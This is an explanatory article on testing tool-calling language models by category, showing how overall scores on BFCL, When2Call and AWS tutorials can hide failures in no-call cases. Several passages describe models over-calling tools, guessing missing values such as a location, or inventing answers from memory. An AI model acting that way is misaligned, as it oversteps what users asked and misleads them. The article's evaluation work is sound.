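# Testing tool-using models by category: how held-out data can reveal failures that an overall score hides

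## What does it mean to test a tool-using model by category?

A large language model only produces text, and its knowledge comes from training data that ends at some date. On its own, it cannot look up today's weather, read a customer's account or send an email. Developers get around this by connecting the model to tools, such as a search engine, a calculator or a company database. Tools are software functions that the model can request while it composes a reply. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from early systems that fetched documents for a model to present-day agents, in which a model takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal.

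Testing a tool-using model by category means sorting the test requests by the kind of situation they present and reporting a separate result for each kind. The categories include situations in which the model should not call a tool. For example, a model with access to a weather service should use it when somebody asks about the weather in Paris, but not when somebody asks for a poem. A single average over all the requests cannot show which kinds of situation the model handles badly.

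### How a tool call works

A tool named get_weather, for example, accepts a location and returns the current conditions there. OpenAI's developer guide *function calling* breaks the process of using such a tool into five steps.

1. The developer's application sends the model the user's question together with a description of the tool: its name, its purpose and a formal list of the arguments it accepts. OpenAI's software inserts this description into the system message, the block of standing instructions ahead of the conversation.
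2. The model returns a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and fills in the arguments: get_weather, with "Paris" as the location.
3. The application runs the function.
4. The application sends the result back to the model, say 25 degrees Celsius, along with the earlier messages.
5. The model writes the final answer for the user, or requests another call.

The model doesn't run tools that the developer supplies. At step 2 it only writes text, which a test program can compare with the expected tool name and arguments. Step 2 is optional, and a response may contain one call or several. According to *Tool use with Claude*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the model decides on each turn whether to request a tool or reply directly under the default setting. Developers can override that setting and force a call, so a test of the model's judgement has to leave it on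 automatic.

### The four actions

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) introduces a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) built around four kinds of response: a tool call, a follow-up question, a statement that the model cannot meet the request, and a direct answer. Depending on the request, any of the four can be right for a model that has only a weather tool and does not know where the user is.

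| Request | Right action | What a good response contains |
|---|---|---|
| What is the weather in Paris? | Call | A request for get_weather with Paris as the location |
| What is the weather? | Ask | A question about which city the user means |
| What was the weather in Paris a year ago today? | Decline | A statement that the tool covers current conditions only |
| What is 25 °C in Fahrenheit? | Answer | 77 °F, with no call |

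A model can easily get the second request wrong while still making a well-formed call. Anthropic warns that a model may guess the missing value, and gives the example of a call with "New York, NY" as the location. The tool would run, but a user in Lisbon would get the temperature in New York. Anthropic's Opus models are much more likely than its Sonnet models to ask for the missing value.

Here, a model declines a request because its tool can't fulfill it, not because the request is harmful. The third request is harmless and concerns the weather, but the tool has no past data to return.

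Anthropic lists stable knowledge, creative tasks and conversation as suited to direct answers. *When2Call* includes a direct answer as one of four possible actions, but it is always wrong there because Ross and colleagues kept only questions that require outside data. A model that answers one of those from memory is making the answer up. Each of the other three actions is correct for some questions.

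### Policy, reward and held-out data

A model's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in a given situation, including the conversation so far and the available tools. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reduces the policy to a function π(x) that equals 1 if the model calls a tool on request x and 0 if it does not. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (Li, 2026), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, uses a richer policy that assigns a probability to each complete candidate call, including its arguments, and to the option of abstaining. A language model's policy is implicit in its parameters, and testers infer it from what the model does.

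A reward is a number that grades the outcome of an action. In reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, the training process makes high-reward actions more likely. Li's grading scheme shows how the numbers can favour calling or holding back. Under its default settings,

*r* = *s* − *c* − 2*u* − 0.05*e*

where *s* is 1 if the task verifiably succeeds and 0 otherwise, *c* is the cost of the service, *u* is 1 if the outcome is unsafe (closing a support ticket without current approval, for instance), and *e* counts records that the call touched without having been part of the request. Abstaining earns 0. A call that costs 0.05 and touches nothing extra thus earns 0.95 if it succeeds, −0.05 if it fails harmlessly and −2.05 if it fails unsafely. Suppose it has a 60% chance of success, a 10% chance of harmless failure and a 30% chance of unsafe failure. The expected reward is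 0.57 − 0.005 − 0.615 = −0.05, so abstaining is the better action even though the call would probably have worked.

The training set is the examples the model learns from. A held-out set, or holdout, is examples that the developers keep out of training and out of every tuning decision, such as how to word a prompt or how confident a model must be before it acts. A developer who tries twenty prompts on the test examples and keeps the best has fitted the system to those examples, even though no training took place. In the main experiments, Li uses separate sets of 6,000 decisions for training, 1,200 decisions for calibrating thresholds and 2,000 tasks for testing, and fixes each policy before looking at its test results.

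A category is a defined subset of the held-out set that is scored separately, such as all requests that leave out a required argument. A no-call case is any example where the model should ask, decline or answer instead of calling a tool. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public benchmark, has named categories like these. One is irrelevance detection, which the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes as checking whether a model refrains from calling a function when none applies. The overall score is a weighted average of the category scores. The simplest choice is to count every example once, which makes each category's weight equal to its share of the test set.

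### Three uses of the word "stratified"

Statisticians call a category a stratum. When a team calls its evaluation stratified, it may mean that it sampled or split the data by category, or that it reported the results that way.

Stratified sampling fixes how many examples each category contributes. In the full *When2Call* test set, the model should call a tool for 1,295 questions, ask a follow-up question for 1,062 and decline 1,295. Ross and colleagues took 100 questions from each category for a smaller test, in which a second language model judges free-form responses.

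A stratified split fixes the mix of categories in the training data and in the test data, and the two mixes need not match. In *When2Call*, a tool call is the right action in 35% of the test questions but in 43% of one of the training sets (4,500 of 10,500). Ross and colleagues included the higher share of calls in training so that the model would not become too reluctant to call tools. They chose the mix for both sets but drew them from different source collections, so this is a looser example of a stratified split than dividing a single pool of examples.

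Stratified reporting means publishing a result for each category. A team can balance its sampling and its split across categories without doing this. For example, it might write 1,000 requests, 250 for each of the four actions, hold out 50 of each, and report only that its model handled 160 of the 200 held-out requests correctly. Readers would know that the model scored 80%, but not whether it made ten mistakes per action or made nearly all 40 on requests it should have declined.

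Patel, Sen and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*. They compared two formats in which a model can issue calls, the usual structured request and a short Python program that the application then runs. They drew 309 examples from eight BFCL categories in proportion to the benchmark's own mix, with a minimum number for the small categories. Their main table gives one overall accuracy for each model and format, but they point out that these totals hide large differences between categories. Averaged over 14 models, the program format trailed by 14.1 percentage points on tasks that require several independent calls at once, and led by 10.0 points in one category of queries from real users. An appendix gives the mean for each category, but only across all 14 models, so a buyer can't use it to find where a particular model is weak.

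That test has a second gap that better reporting would not close. In all eight categories, the correct response includes at least one call. This suits a study of call formats, but a model that called a tool in response to every message could score full marks.

In their main table, Ross and colleagues report two overall measures for *When2Call* and one specific failure rate, the share of questions on which a model requests a tool even though the prompt offered none. An appendix gives the full breakdown in grids that count how often the model chose each action when a given action was right.

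### Over-calling and under-calling

A model can make two errors when deciding whether to call a tool. Over-calling means calling a tool in a no-call case, and under-calling means failing to call one when the request requires it. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call* (a different paper from the one by Wu and colleagues), illustrate over-calling with a Spotify request that lacked a song name and a device. The model made the call anyway instead of asking. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, labels the two errors Unnecessary-Tool-Use and Tool-Skip and measures each on its own set of tasks.

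The two-by-two table below shows the two errors, with counts from *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the open model Qwen3-8B a calculator and 4,000 arithmetic problems.

| | Model called the tool | Model did not call |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool necessary** | 438 (correct) | 140 (under-calling) |
| **Tool unnecessary** | 1,526 (over-calling) | 1,896 (correct) |

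A category result is the error rate within one category, so its denominator is the number of problems in that category. Cheng and colleagues instead express Qwen3-8B's errors as shares of all 4,000 problems, which gives 38.2% over-calling and 3.5% under-calling. The under-calling rate is much higher within its own category, because only 578 problems required the calculator and the model skipped it on 140 of them, or 24%. It over-called on 1,526 of the other 3,422, or 45%. Reporting both rates also reveals differences between models with similar overall error rates. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose wrongly on 38.5% of the problems, close to Qwen3-8B's 41.7%, but it over-called on 14% of the problems that did not require the calculator and under-called on 74% of those that did.

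A problem's place in the table depends on what "necessary" means. Cheng and colleagues had each model try every problem ten times without the calculator, and counted the tool as necessary for that problem if the model failed even once. Allowing more failures would move problems from the upper row to the lower. The same sum can also be in the upper row for a weak model and the lower row for a strong one, but most earlier tests give each question one label for all models. The definition matters little for a question about the current weather in Paris, since no model can have learned the answer in training.

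The table also groups together everything a model might do instead of calling a tool. If a user asks "What is the weather?" without naming a city and the model makes up an answer, the table counts the response as correct because the model made no call. Scoring by the four actions would count it as a mistake. Ross and colleagues criticise BFCL's irrelevance category for the same problem, since it checks only whether the model makes a call and not what it does instead.

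Wu and colleagues point out that over-calling adds delay, extra text that the user pays for, and fees for outside services, which can exceed the cost of the model itself. If the tool acts on the world, an unwarranted call can also do something nobody requested, such as issue a refund. An unnecessary search can also make the answer worse. Wu and colleagues had the model GPT-OSS-120B describe 500 people, places and other entities, once without web search and once with search required. Search worsened 48 of the 150 descriptions that were already highly accurate without it. It improved 154 of the other 350, and under-calling would forgo those improvements.

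Reducing unnecessary tool calls can make a model miss necessary ones. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), prompts that discouraged tool use reduced calls at every level of difficulty, including on hard tasks where the models needed the tool.

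## How can a good overall score hide a failing category?

If a model makes fewer unnecessary tool calls but misses more necessary ones, the overall score shows only the net effect. How large a failure the score can hide depends on each category's weight.

### The lowest category score that a total allows

Let *a*ₖ be the model's accuracy in category *k* and *w*ₖ the weight of that category, with all the weights adding up to 1. The overall score *A* is

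*A* = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ

Suppose a reader knows only *A* and *w*ₖ, and wants to know how badly the model could have done in category *k*. The worst possibility is that the model got everything else right. The other categories then contribute 1 − *w*ₖ to the score, and category *k* contributed whatever remains, *A* − (1 − *w*ₖ). Dividing that remainder by the category's weight gives its accuracy:

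lowest possible *a*ₖ = max(0, (*A* − (1 − *w*ₖ)) / *w*ₖ)

The formula includes the zero because an accuracy can't be negative. If a model scores 90% overall and a category has 10% of the weight, the formula gives (0.90 − 0.90) / 0.10 = 0, so the model may have failed every example in that category.

| Overall score | Category has 5% of the weight | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% |
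| 90% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| 95% | 0% | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 99% | 80% | 90% | 96% | 98% |

A model that scores 90% on a test of 1,000 equally weighted examples makes 100 mistakes, so it could fail every example in a category of 100 or fewer. In general, accuracy in a category could be zero whenever the category's share of the total weight is no larger than the overall error rate. If a team writes its test mainly from requests that its tools can serve, the categories where the model should not call a tool will be small, and the overall score will reveal very little about them.

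This is a worst case rather than a forecast, since most weaknesses spread over several categories. An overall score can hide over-calling more easily, because that one habit causes the same mistake in every no-call case and does no harm where a call is right.

### Levels, changes and comparisons

Suppose a model should call a tool in 60% of a test's cases, ask a question in 25% and decline in 15%. A model that calls a tool every time, and always gets the tool and arguments right when a call is warranted, scores 60% overall but fails every case where it should ask or decline.

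This always-call policy's score equals the weight of the call cases, so a team can calculate it before testing any model. On *When2Call*, it would be 35%. A model that gets 62% on the 60/25/15 test scores two points higher than a policy that uses no judgement.

An overall score can also rise after an update that makes one category much worse. Suppose a model scores 90% in every category, and its developers retrain it. Accuracy falls to 60% in a category with 5% of the weight and rises to 92% in every other category. The new overall score is 0.95 × 92 + 0.05 × 60 = 90.4%, so a team that accepts any update with a higher overall score would release this one, even though the error rate in the small category has gone from 10% to 40%. With these weights, a one-point gain in every other category offsets a 19-point loss in the small one.

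A similar problem affects comparisons between models, because the mix of cases in a test can determine which model scores higher overall, perhaps without the test's designer realizing it. For example, model X might score 95% on call cases and 40% on no-call cases, while model Y scores 85% and 90%. X is 10 points ahead on call cases and 50 points behind on no-call cases. If *p* is the share of call cases in the test, X leads overall only when 10*p* > 50(1 − *p*), or when *p* is more than 5/6 (about 83%). On a test with 90% call cases, X wins by 89.5% to 85.5%. On a test with equal numbers of each, Y wins by 87.5% to 67.5%.

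This reversal is easy to confuse with Simpson's paradox, in which one model leads in every category and still trails overall. Simpson's paradox can occur only when the categories are weighted differently for each model, because with the same weights, higher scores in every category give a higher average. Suppose model P scores 95% on call cases and 60% on no-call cases, on a test with equal numbers of each, for a total of 77.5%. Model Q scores 90% and 50%, but its test has nine call cases for every no-call case, so its total is 86%.

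Two developers who each report results on a private test set could easily produce such a comparison. One could also arise by accident within a single benchmark. BFCL's software has an option that skips any example with no stored response and scores the rest, so two models missing different responses would be scored on different mixes of examples. The package's documentation, PyPI's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, warns that scores produced this way may not match the official leaderboard.

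Giving both models the same test avoids Simpson's paradox. X and Y are each better at something, so the choice between them still depends on how often no-call cases arise in use and how much harm a mistake in those cases does.

### A training run with one reported reward

In April 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, published a tutorial on training Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a small open model, to use tools. In *Accelerate agentic tool calling with serverless model customization in Amazon SageMaker AI*, Mullennex, Saleh and Kari (2026) wanted the model to learn when to call a tool, when to ask for missing information and when to refuse.

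They used an AI coding tool to write 1,500 training examples for five tools covering weather, flights, translation, currency conversion and statistics. They instructed it to write 60% of the examples with everything the tool needs ("Get weather for San Francisco"), 25% with a required value missing ("Get the weather"), and 15% with a harmful or out-of-scope request.

They then trained the model by reinforcement learning. For each prompt, the model wrote eight responses, a program scored them, and training reinforced those that scored above the average for that prompt. A call scored 1 if the tool and arguments were right, 0.5 if the tool was right but an argument was wrong, and 0 if the tool was wrong. When the model should have asked or refused, the program checked whether it had made a call and gave it 0 if it had.

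The team tested the model on 300 examples held out of training. These covered the same three behaviours but used tools new to the model, including a restaurant search and a stock price lookup. The average reward rose from 0.35 to 0.55. Mullennex and colleagues conclude that the trained model calls the right function when it should, asks for missing information and refuses when appropriate.

That conclusion has three parts, and one average can't show whether each part is true. The tutorial reports several other measures, such as the share of responses that match the reference answer character for character (11% before training, 21% after), but they too are averages over all 300 examples. It doesn't give the results or the number of test examples for each behaviour.

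The calculations below therefore show only what could produce the reported score, and are not findings about the model. Suppose the test had the same 60/25/15 mix as the training data, or 180, 75 and 45 examples, and that a response earned 1 whenever it correctly avoided a call. The table shows one way to get the reward of 0.35 before training and four ways to get 0.55 afterwards.

| Possible pattern | Call cases | Ask cases | Decline cases | Average reward |
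|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| After: similar results everywhere | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| After: better calls, no refusals | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.55 |
| After: a call every time | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0.55 |
| After: no better at calls, perfect restraint | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.55 |

A developer can't tell from the reported reward whether to add more examples of requests to decline. They would add them if they saw that the model never refused, but would do the opposite if it declined every request it should and made poor tool calls.

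The tutorial also shows the trained model responding to a request for a nearby restaurant by asking about the cuisine or location, so it did not call a tool every time. But one sample response can't show how often the model does this, and the tutorial includes no example of a refusal. The scoring rule may also have the same weakness as BFCL's irrelevance category and give a refusal the same reward as a question about the missing value.

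A separate tutorial, AWS's *Improve your agent’s tool-calling accuracy with SFT and DPO on Amazon SageMaker*, uses a test whose mix of question types is public. It describes training Qwen3-1.7B in two rounds on data from *When2Call* and reports that accuracy on the benchmark rose from 41.57% to 71.06%. If the final figure is plain accuracy over the 3,652 test questions, the model answered 2,595 correctly. The correct behaviour is to call a tool or decline on 2,590 of the questions, and to ask for missing information on the other 1,062. A model could therefore reach the reported accuracy by getting every question in the first group right and only five in the second. Such an extreme result is unlikely after training on examples of all these behaviours, but the benchmark labels every question, so reporting a count for each category would have taken little extra work.

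### How BFCL weights its categories

BFCL publishes category scores, and its history shows how much the overall score depends on the way they are combined. According to *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark has become the de facto standard for evaluating function calls. It covers single and parallel calls in several programming languages, abstaining from calls, and multi-step tasks. Its maintainers have expanded it three times. The second version added "live" requests contributed by users, the third added multi-turn conversations, and the fourth added web search and memory tasks.

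In a typical irrelevance case, the user asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 metres and a height of 5 metres, but the only available tool calculates body mass index. The model passes if it makes no tool call, whatever else it writes.

That rule can inflate a model's overall score if every example counts equally. In the data for the fourth version, 884 of the 2,251 examples in the live part are irrelevance cases. A model that never produced a readable call, for instance because it got the format wrong every time, would pass all 884 and score 39% on the live part without using a tool correctly once.

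The leaderboard of 20 September 2024 included a model much like this. *Hammer* (Lin, Wen and colleagues, 2024), a paper about training small models to call functions, reprints the full table. Its ten columns cover eight kinds of call, irrelevance, and relevance, which tests whether the model makes a call when a suitable tool is available. Hermes-2-Theta-Llama-3-70B scored 100% on irrelevance and 0% in the nine columns that require a call. Its overall score was 10% because the leaderboard then used the plain mean of the ten columns. This kind of average limits the credit for never making a call to a tenth of the total.

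Always calling a function lowered the overall score much less. The table has two entries for mistral-large-2407 in function-calling mode, labelled "FC Any" and "FC Auto". Lin and colleagues don't explain the labels, but the scores are consistent with "FC Any" forcing a call and "FC Auto" leaving the choice to the model.

| | FC Any | FC Auto |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the eight call columns | 87.03% | 82.60% |
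| Relevance | 100% | 78.05% |
| Irrelevance | 0.34% | 48.93% |
| Overall score | 79.66% | 78.78% |
| Rank | 14 | 23 |

The version that called a tool in nearly every no-call case ranked nine places higher than FC Auto. Part of its advantage was real, since FC Auto had missed some calls it should have made. But the relevance column also had an outsized effect. The scores in that column are all multiples of 1/41, so it appears to have contained only 41 examples, and the 22-point gap between the two versions comes to nine of them. Without that column, FC Auto would have led by 78.86% to 77.40%.

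The fourth version, known as V4, replaced the plain mean with fixed weights. As documented in EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*, a guide to running the benchmark in a separate evaluation toolkit, the formula is

overall = 0.4 × agentic + 0.3 × multi-turn + 0.1 × live + 0.1 × non-live + 0.1 × hallucination

"Agentic" covers the search and memory tasks, and "hallucination" covers the irrelevance cases. Relevance no longer counts toward the overall score. The weights differ a good deal from each category's share of the examples, based on the counts EvalScope lists.

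| Group | Examples | Share of examples | Weight in the overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic (search and memory) | 665 | 13% | 40% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 800 | 16% | 30% |
| Live calls | 1,351 | 26% | 10% |
| Non-live calls | 1,150 | 23% | 10% |
| Hallucination (irrelevance) | 1,124 | 22% | 10% |
| Relevance | 16 | 0.3% | 0% |

Under this formula, a model that calls a tool in every irrelevance case loses 10 points. It may lose more in the multi-turn group, where two of the four categories involve a missing function or a missing parameter. Each category makes up a quarter of the group's score, or 7.5% of the total. A model that failed both of those categories and every irrelevance case, but got everything else right, would still score 75%.

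EvalScope shows a sample run of qwen-plus with ten examples per category. The model scored 95% on hallucination, 36% on agentic tasks and 52% overall. A hallucination score of zero would have lowered the overall score to about 43%, and a gain of 24 points on agentic tasks would have brought it back to 52%. A model with that overall score could have scored zero in any single group in the table, even the one with 40% of the weight.

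BFCL counts any category a developer doesn't run as zero in the overall score, according to its documentation on PyPI. Developers therefore can't raise the total by leaving out the no-call cases, but a low total may reflect missing tests rather than a poor model.

### Four ways to combine category scores

We can test the alternatives on two models, X and Y, that each receive the same mix of 1,000 requests, 900 that require a tool call and 100 that do not. X makes 45 mistakes on the requests that require a call and 60 on those that do not. Y makes 135 mistakes on the first group and 10 on the second.

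| Measure | Model X | Model Y | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry-weighted score | 89.5% | 85.5% | X |
| Macro-average | 67.5% | 87.5% | Y |
| Total cost, if a no-call mistake costs five times as much | 345 | 185 | Y |
| Worst-category score | 40% | 85% | Y |

An entry-weighted score counts every example equally. If the test has the same mix of requests as real use, the score estimates the share of requests that the model will handle correctly. Many test sets can't be assumed to match real use, because their mix reflects which examples were easy to write or collect. That mix also determines how much each category counts toward the score.

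The macro-average is the plain mean of the category scores. It gives a small category the same weight as a large one, but the result depends on how finely the test's author divides the categories. In BFCL's 2024 table, calls filled eight columns and irrelevance filled one, so calls had eight times the weight. Merging the eight columns into one would have given the two equal weight without changing any examples. The macro-average also gives each example in a very small category a large influence, as with the 41 relevance cases.

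A cost-weighted score assigns a penalty to each kind of mistake. If *n*ₖ is the number of examples in category *k* and *c*ₖ is the penalty for a mistake there, the total penalty is the sum of *n*ₖ(1 − *a*ₖ)*c*ₖ over all categories, and lower is better. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake on a call case and *c* for a mistake on a no-call case, X's total is 45 + 60*c* and Y's is 135 + 10*c*, so X is better when *c* is below 1.8. That might hold if the tool is a quick web search and an unnecessary call wastes a second, but it would not hold if the tool issues refunds. Under the default settings of Li's reward scheme, an unsafe call loses 41 times as much as one that fails harmlessly. With *c* at 41, X's total would be 2,505 and Y's would be 545.

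Entry weighting treats every mistake as equally serious, so a team that uses it has made an assumption about how much mistakes matter, even if it never discussed the question. *Benchy* (2026) proposes a language for describing benchmarks that would make such assumptions explicit. Its weights apply to parts of a model's output, not to categories of request. For example, the author of a test of invoice data extraction might give the total a weight of 5 and the date a weight of 1. Every part must have an explicit weight, so an author who wants to ignore one has to give it a weight of zero. Under the same rule for categories, the test by Patel and colleagues would have had to list a weight of zero for no-call cases.

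The worst-category score is the lowest accuracy in any category. It needs no weights, and a score of 85% means that the model reached at least 85% in every category of the test. However, a model that improved in every category except its weakest would have the same score, and the weakest category might hardly matter to users. If that category is small, a few unlucky examples can set the score for the entire model. The score can also miss failures in subgroups that nobody has labelled, which researchers in medical imaging call "hidden stratification".

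### The case for one number

Category scores often don't settle which model to buy or which training run to keep, because each candidate leads in some category. *Moving Beyond Downstream Task Accuracy for Information Retrieval Benchmarking* (2022) makes this argument about search systems, which differ in accuracy, speed and cost. It considers ranking them by accuracy within a limit on cost or delay, by cost or delay among systems that meet a minimum accuracy, or by one weighted score that combines everything. Only the weighted score ranks every system, since the other methods leave out those that miss the limit. The paper favours Dynascores, a weighted score in which the leaderboard's creator chooses the weights to reflect how much each measure matters.

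An overall score with weights fixed in advance also makes it harder for developers to advertise only their best results. BFCL V4 has 22 categories, so a developer who can choose among them can nearly always find some good results.

Both arguments support having a total, but not publishing it alone, and the first depends on the weights suiting the person who uses the ranking. A company whose tool issues refunds and a company whose tool searches the web should rank X and Y differently, so no single ranking can serve both. The weights can also affect how models are trained. When Lin and colleagues varied the share of no-call examples in their training data, irrelevance detection and calling moved in opposite directions, and they chose about 10% because it gave the best overall result on BFCL. With other weights, the best share might well have been different.

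The 2022 paper on search systems mentions a compromise between the two approaches, excluding systems that miss a threshold and ranking the rest by a weighted score. For tool use, a team could require at least 70% in every category before looking at the total. X scored 40% on no-call cases, so it would drop out however well it did on calls. The team would still have a single number for the final choice, but a good result in one category couldn't make up for a failure in another.

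Readers with different priorities also need the category scores and the weights so that they can recompute the total. For example, anyone who compared the two Mistral entries only by overall score would have picked the version that called a tool almost every time. The consequences of that choice are visible only in the other ten columns.

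## How are the categories chosen?

A minimum score for every category protects users only from failures that fall inside one of the categories. A team can define most categories before testing, based on what it knows about the tools and the people who will use them. It finds other categories afterwards by studying the model's mistakes, and has to check these again on new examples.

### Categories defined in advance

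The simplest division is by correct action: call a tool, ask the user a question, decline, or answer directly. This is too coarse on its own, because a call can be wrong for several reasons. A shop's assistant, for example, might have one tool that looks up an order and another that issues a refund.

| Why no call is right | Example | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| No tool fits | "When will the blue jacket be back in stock?" | Decline |
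| A required value is missing | "I'd like a refund," with no order number | Ask |
| The answer is already known | "What was the total again?" just after an order look-up | Answer |
| The rules forbid it | A refund request 14 months after purchase, when the shop allows 30 days | Decline |

The jacket question and the late refund both call for a refusal, but a model could easily get one right and the other wrong. To decline the jacket question, it has to notice that neither tool covers stock levels. The refund tool does fit the late request, so the model has to apply the shop's policy to decline it. The AWS training set described earlier put harmful and out-of-scope requests into a single category, so even a separate score for that category would have mixed the two skills.

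The number of tools offered also matters. Ross and colleagues expect requests with several tools to be harder, because the model has to work out whether any of them fits. In the *When2Call* test set, 2,682 questions come with two or more tools, 712 with one and 258 with none. If a model makes a call when it has no tools, it must have invented the tool.

Teams can also divide requests by domain, such as weather, food ordering or customer records. They can divide them by consequence too, separating tools that only read data, like the order look-up, from tools that change it, like the refund tool.

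Medical testers have more experience with this kind of planning. In *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues, 2022), a committee of developers, pathologists and researchers recommends deciding which subsets are relevant, based on the product's intended use, before collecting any test data. It also recommends reporting why and how each subset was chosen. Following this advice, the shop would start with its list of tools, its refund policy and a sample of real customer messages.

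### Which combinations to fill

The number of combinations of these properties grows quickly. Suppose the shop's team distinguishes five situations (a call is right, or one of the four reasons against it applies), three levels for the number of tools (none, one, several), six domains and two kinds of consequence. That makes 5 × 3 × 6 × 2 = 180 combinations, or cells, and a test of 1,000 requests would average five or six examples per cell.

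Some cells are impossible. When no tools are available, a call is never correct, no tool can be missing a required value, and there is no consequence to record. Removing the impossible cells still leaves 138, so 50 examples in each would take 6,900 requests.

The usual way out is to label each request with all four properties and report each property separately. This gives 5 + 3 + 6 + 2 = 16 results, and every request counts toward four of them. But separate results can hide a weakness that appears only when two properties occur together. In this invented example, each of the four inner cells has 50 requests:

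| | Tool reads data | Tool changes data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No tool fits** | 96% | 64% | 80% |
| **A value is missing** | 64% | 96% | 80% |
| **Both** | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The model makes 18 mistakes in the 50 cases where the refund tool is available but doesn't fit the request, yet every row and column total is still 80%. The team should deliberately fill some combined cells with test cases. These should include the refund cells, because mistakes there are expensive, and refund requests without an order number, because customers send them every day. Questions about store opening hours with no tools available probably don't need their own cell.

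The mix of examples in each category also matters. Homeyer and colleagues point out that subsets overlap, and that one may differ from the rest in an unintended way. In pathology, for example, the choice of slide scanner should not depend on the patient's age. If the shop's team happened to leave out values mostly in refund requests, a low score on requests with missing values might come from a problem with refunds.

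### How *When2Call* builds matched cases

Ross and colleagues avoided much of this problem by making their no-call cases out of call cases. They worked in five steps.

1. They took questions from BFCL's live set, which people had written, along with the correct tool call for each. Some questions came with one tool and others with several.
2. They had a language model, Mixtral 8x22B, classify what each question required. They kept questions that depend on real-time information, a database or specialised software, and dropped those that a knowledgeable model could answer unaided, such as the atomic number of oxygen.
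3. They left each remaining question unchanged as a case where a call is right.
4. To make a case where the model should ask, they picked one required parameter of the correct tool and had Mixtral rewrite the question without it. Mixtral had to keep all the other values and avoid phrases such as "a specific date" that would draw attention to the gap.
5. To make a case where the model should decline, they gave Mixtral the tool's description and had it write a related question that the tool could not answer.

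This produced the test set's 1,295 call cases, 1,062 ask cases and 1,295 decline cases. There are fewer ask cases because Ross and colleagues made them only from tools with at least two required parameters. If a tool has just one, removing it from the request leaves an almost empty question, such as "What is the current stock price?" The request "What is the weather?" would not have qualified, since get_weather requires only a location.

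Matching makes a mistake easier to interpret. Suppose a booking tool requires a restaurant, a time and a party size. A model correctly handles "Book a table for four at Luigi's at 7 pm", but when the user leaves out "for four", it makes up a number and books anyway. The topic and the tool can't explain the mistake, because the model handled both in the first request. If the call cases were about restaurants and the ask cases were about tax returns, the change of topic or tool could explain it.

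A team can also count the pairs in which the model gets both versions right. A model that always calls a tool might pass every complete request but would pass no pairs. The pair score adds information even for less extreme models, because one that gets 80% of the complete requests and 70% of the incomplete ones right may have gotten both right in anywhere from 50% to 70% of pairs.

The decline cases are a looser match, since they share a tool with the original but have a new question. They also differ in style because Mixtral was instructed to write one complete sentence of roughly 10 to 30 words, ending in a question mark, while the people who wrote the original questions had no such rules. A model trained on questions from the same process could in principle learn to decline anything written in that style.

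### Near misses

A near-miss case is a no-call case that closely resembles one where the offered tool would be right. Many of BFCL's irrelevance cases are much easier, like the one that offers a body mass index calculator for a question about the area of a triangle. The model only has to notice that the topics don't match. Ross and colleagues give a harder example, in which a user asks about grades and the model has access to a database of student records. The topic is the same, so the model has to compare what the tool returns with what the user wants. The requests with a missing value are even closer to cases where the model should call the tool, since the offered tool is the right one.

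A good score on unrelated tools therefore may not carry over to near misses. Among the open models that Ross and colleagues tested, xLAM 7B FC-R had the best score on BFCL's irrelevance cases (79.8%) and the worst accuracy on *When2Call* (42.7%). Near misses explain only part of this difference, because *When2Call* also counts asking a question when the model should decline as a mistake. A cleaner comparison would keep the requests and scoring the same and change only how closely the offered tool resembles the right one.

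Both off-topic requests and near misses deserve a category. Customers do ask a shop's assistant about the weather, and a model that responds by calling the refund tool has a more basic problem than one that confuses records with grades. The test's author must check near misses more carefully, because some may be answerable after all. Ross and colleagues found that Mixtral occasionally wrote a supposedly unanswerable question that the tool could answer.

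### Categories nobody thought to name

Even a carefully planned set of categories can miss an important group. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied this problem in systems that read X-rays. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour, and a system may do badly on one of them while its overall result looks excellent. They call this problem hidden stratification, and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important groups. They tried three ways of finding these groups.

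In **schema completion**, an expert lists the subgroups in advance and labels the test images accordingly. A radiologist did this for a system that detects hip fractures. The system caught 98.1% of fractures overall, but only 90.0% of subtle ones and 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone. This method can't reveal a subgroup the expert leaves out, and a new treatment or disease can make the list out of date.

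In **error auditing**, someone looks through the system's mistakes for patterns. A radiologist reviewed the errors of a system that detects collapsed lungs and noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The system was therefore doing worst on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether a drain was visible. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the system rates a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The overall AUC was 0.87 because 80% of the cases had drains. An auditor can find patterns that nobody predicted, but may overlook a rare one.

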